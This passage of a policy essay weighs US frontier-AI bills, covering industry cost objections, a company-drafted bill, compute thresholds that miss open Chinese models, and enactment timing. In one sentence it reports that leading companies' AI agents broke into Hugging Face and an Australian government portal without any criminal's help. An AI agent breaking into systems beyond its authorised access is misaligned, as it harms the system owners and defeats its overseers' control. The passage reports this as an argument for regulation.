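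Industry groups object to the cost and the intrusion. NetChoice, which represents technology companies, said that the audits and data-sharing in the June draft could expose trade secrets. A small government team could do the work, since the Institute for Security and Technology notes that there are only about five frontier developers. This would partly answer the objections, because it would avoid creating a new industry of private auditors who see everyone's secrets. Letting companies write the rules is also risky. In October *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argued that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model.

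A more serious objection is that none of these American measures binds the Chinese companies that publish the strongest open models. The July version of the FRONTIER Act applied only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Covenant-72B, the largest model that volunteers have trained over the internet, used about 200 times fewer. All three bills together would hardly affect a ransomware gang. But they could still be worth passing, because their purpose is to control the companies whose models are ahead, and whose agents broke into Hugging Face and an Australian government portal without any criminal's help.

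Timing is a bigger weakness. The SAFE AI Act will lapse and have to be reintroduced if it does not pass by 3 January 2027, when the present Congress ends. Even if it passes, most of its measures would not take effect until 18 months after it became law, although officials could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once. Open models trail closed ones by about four to seven months. If that gap holds, then about a year before most of the act's rules applied, anyone could download a model equivalent to the strongest one on sale when it became law.
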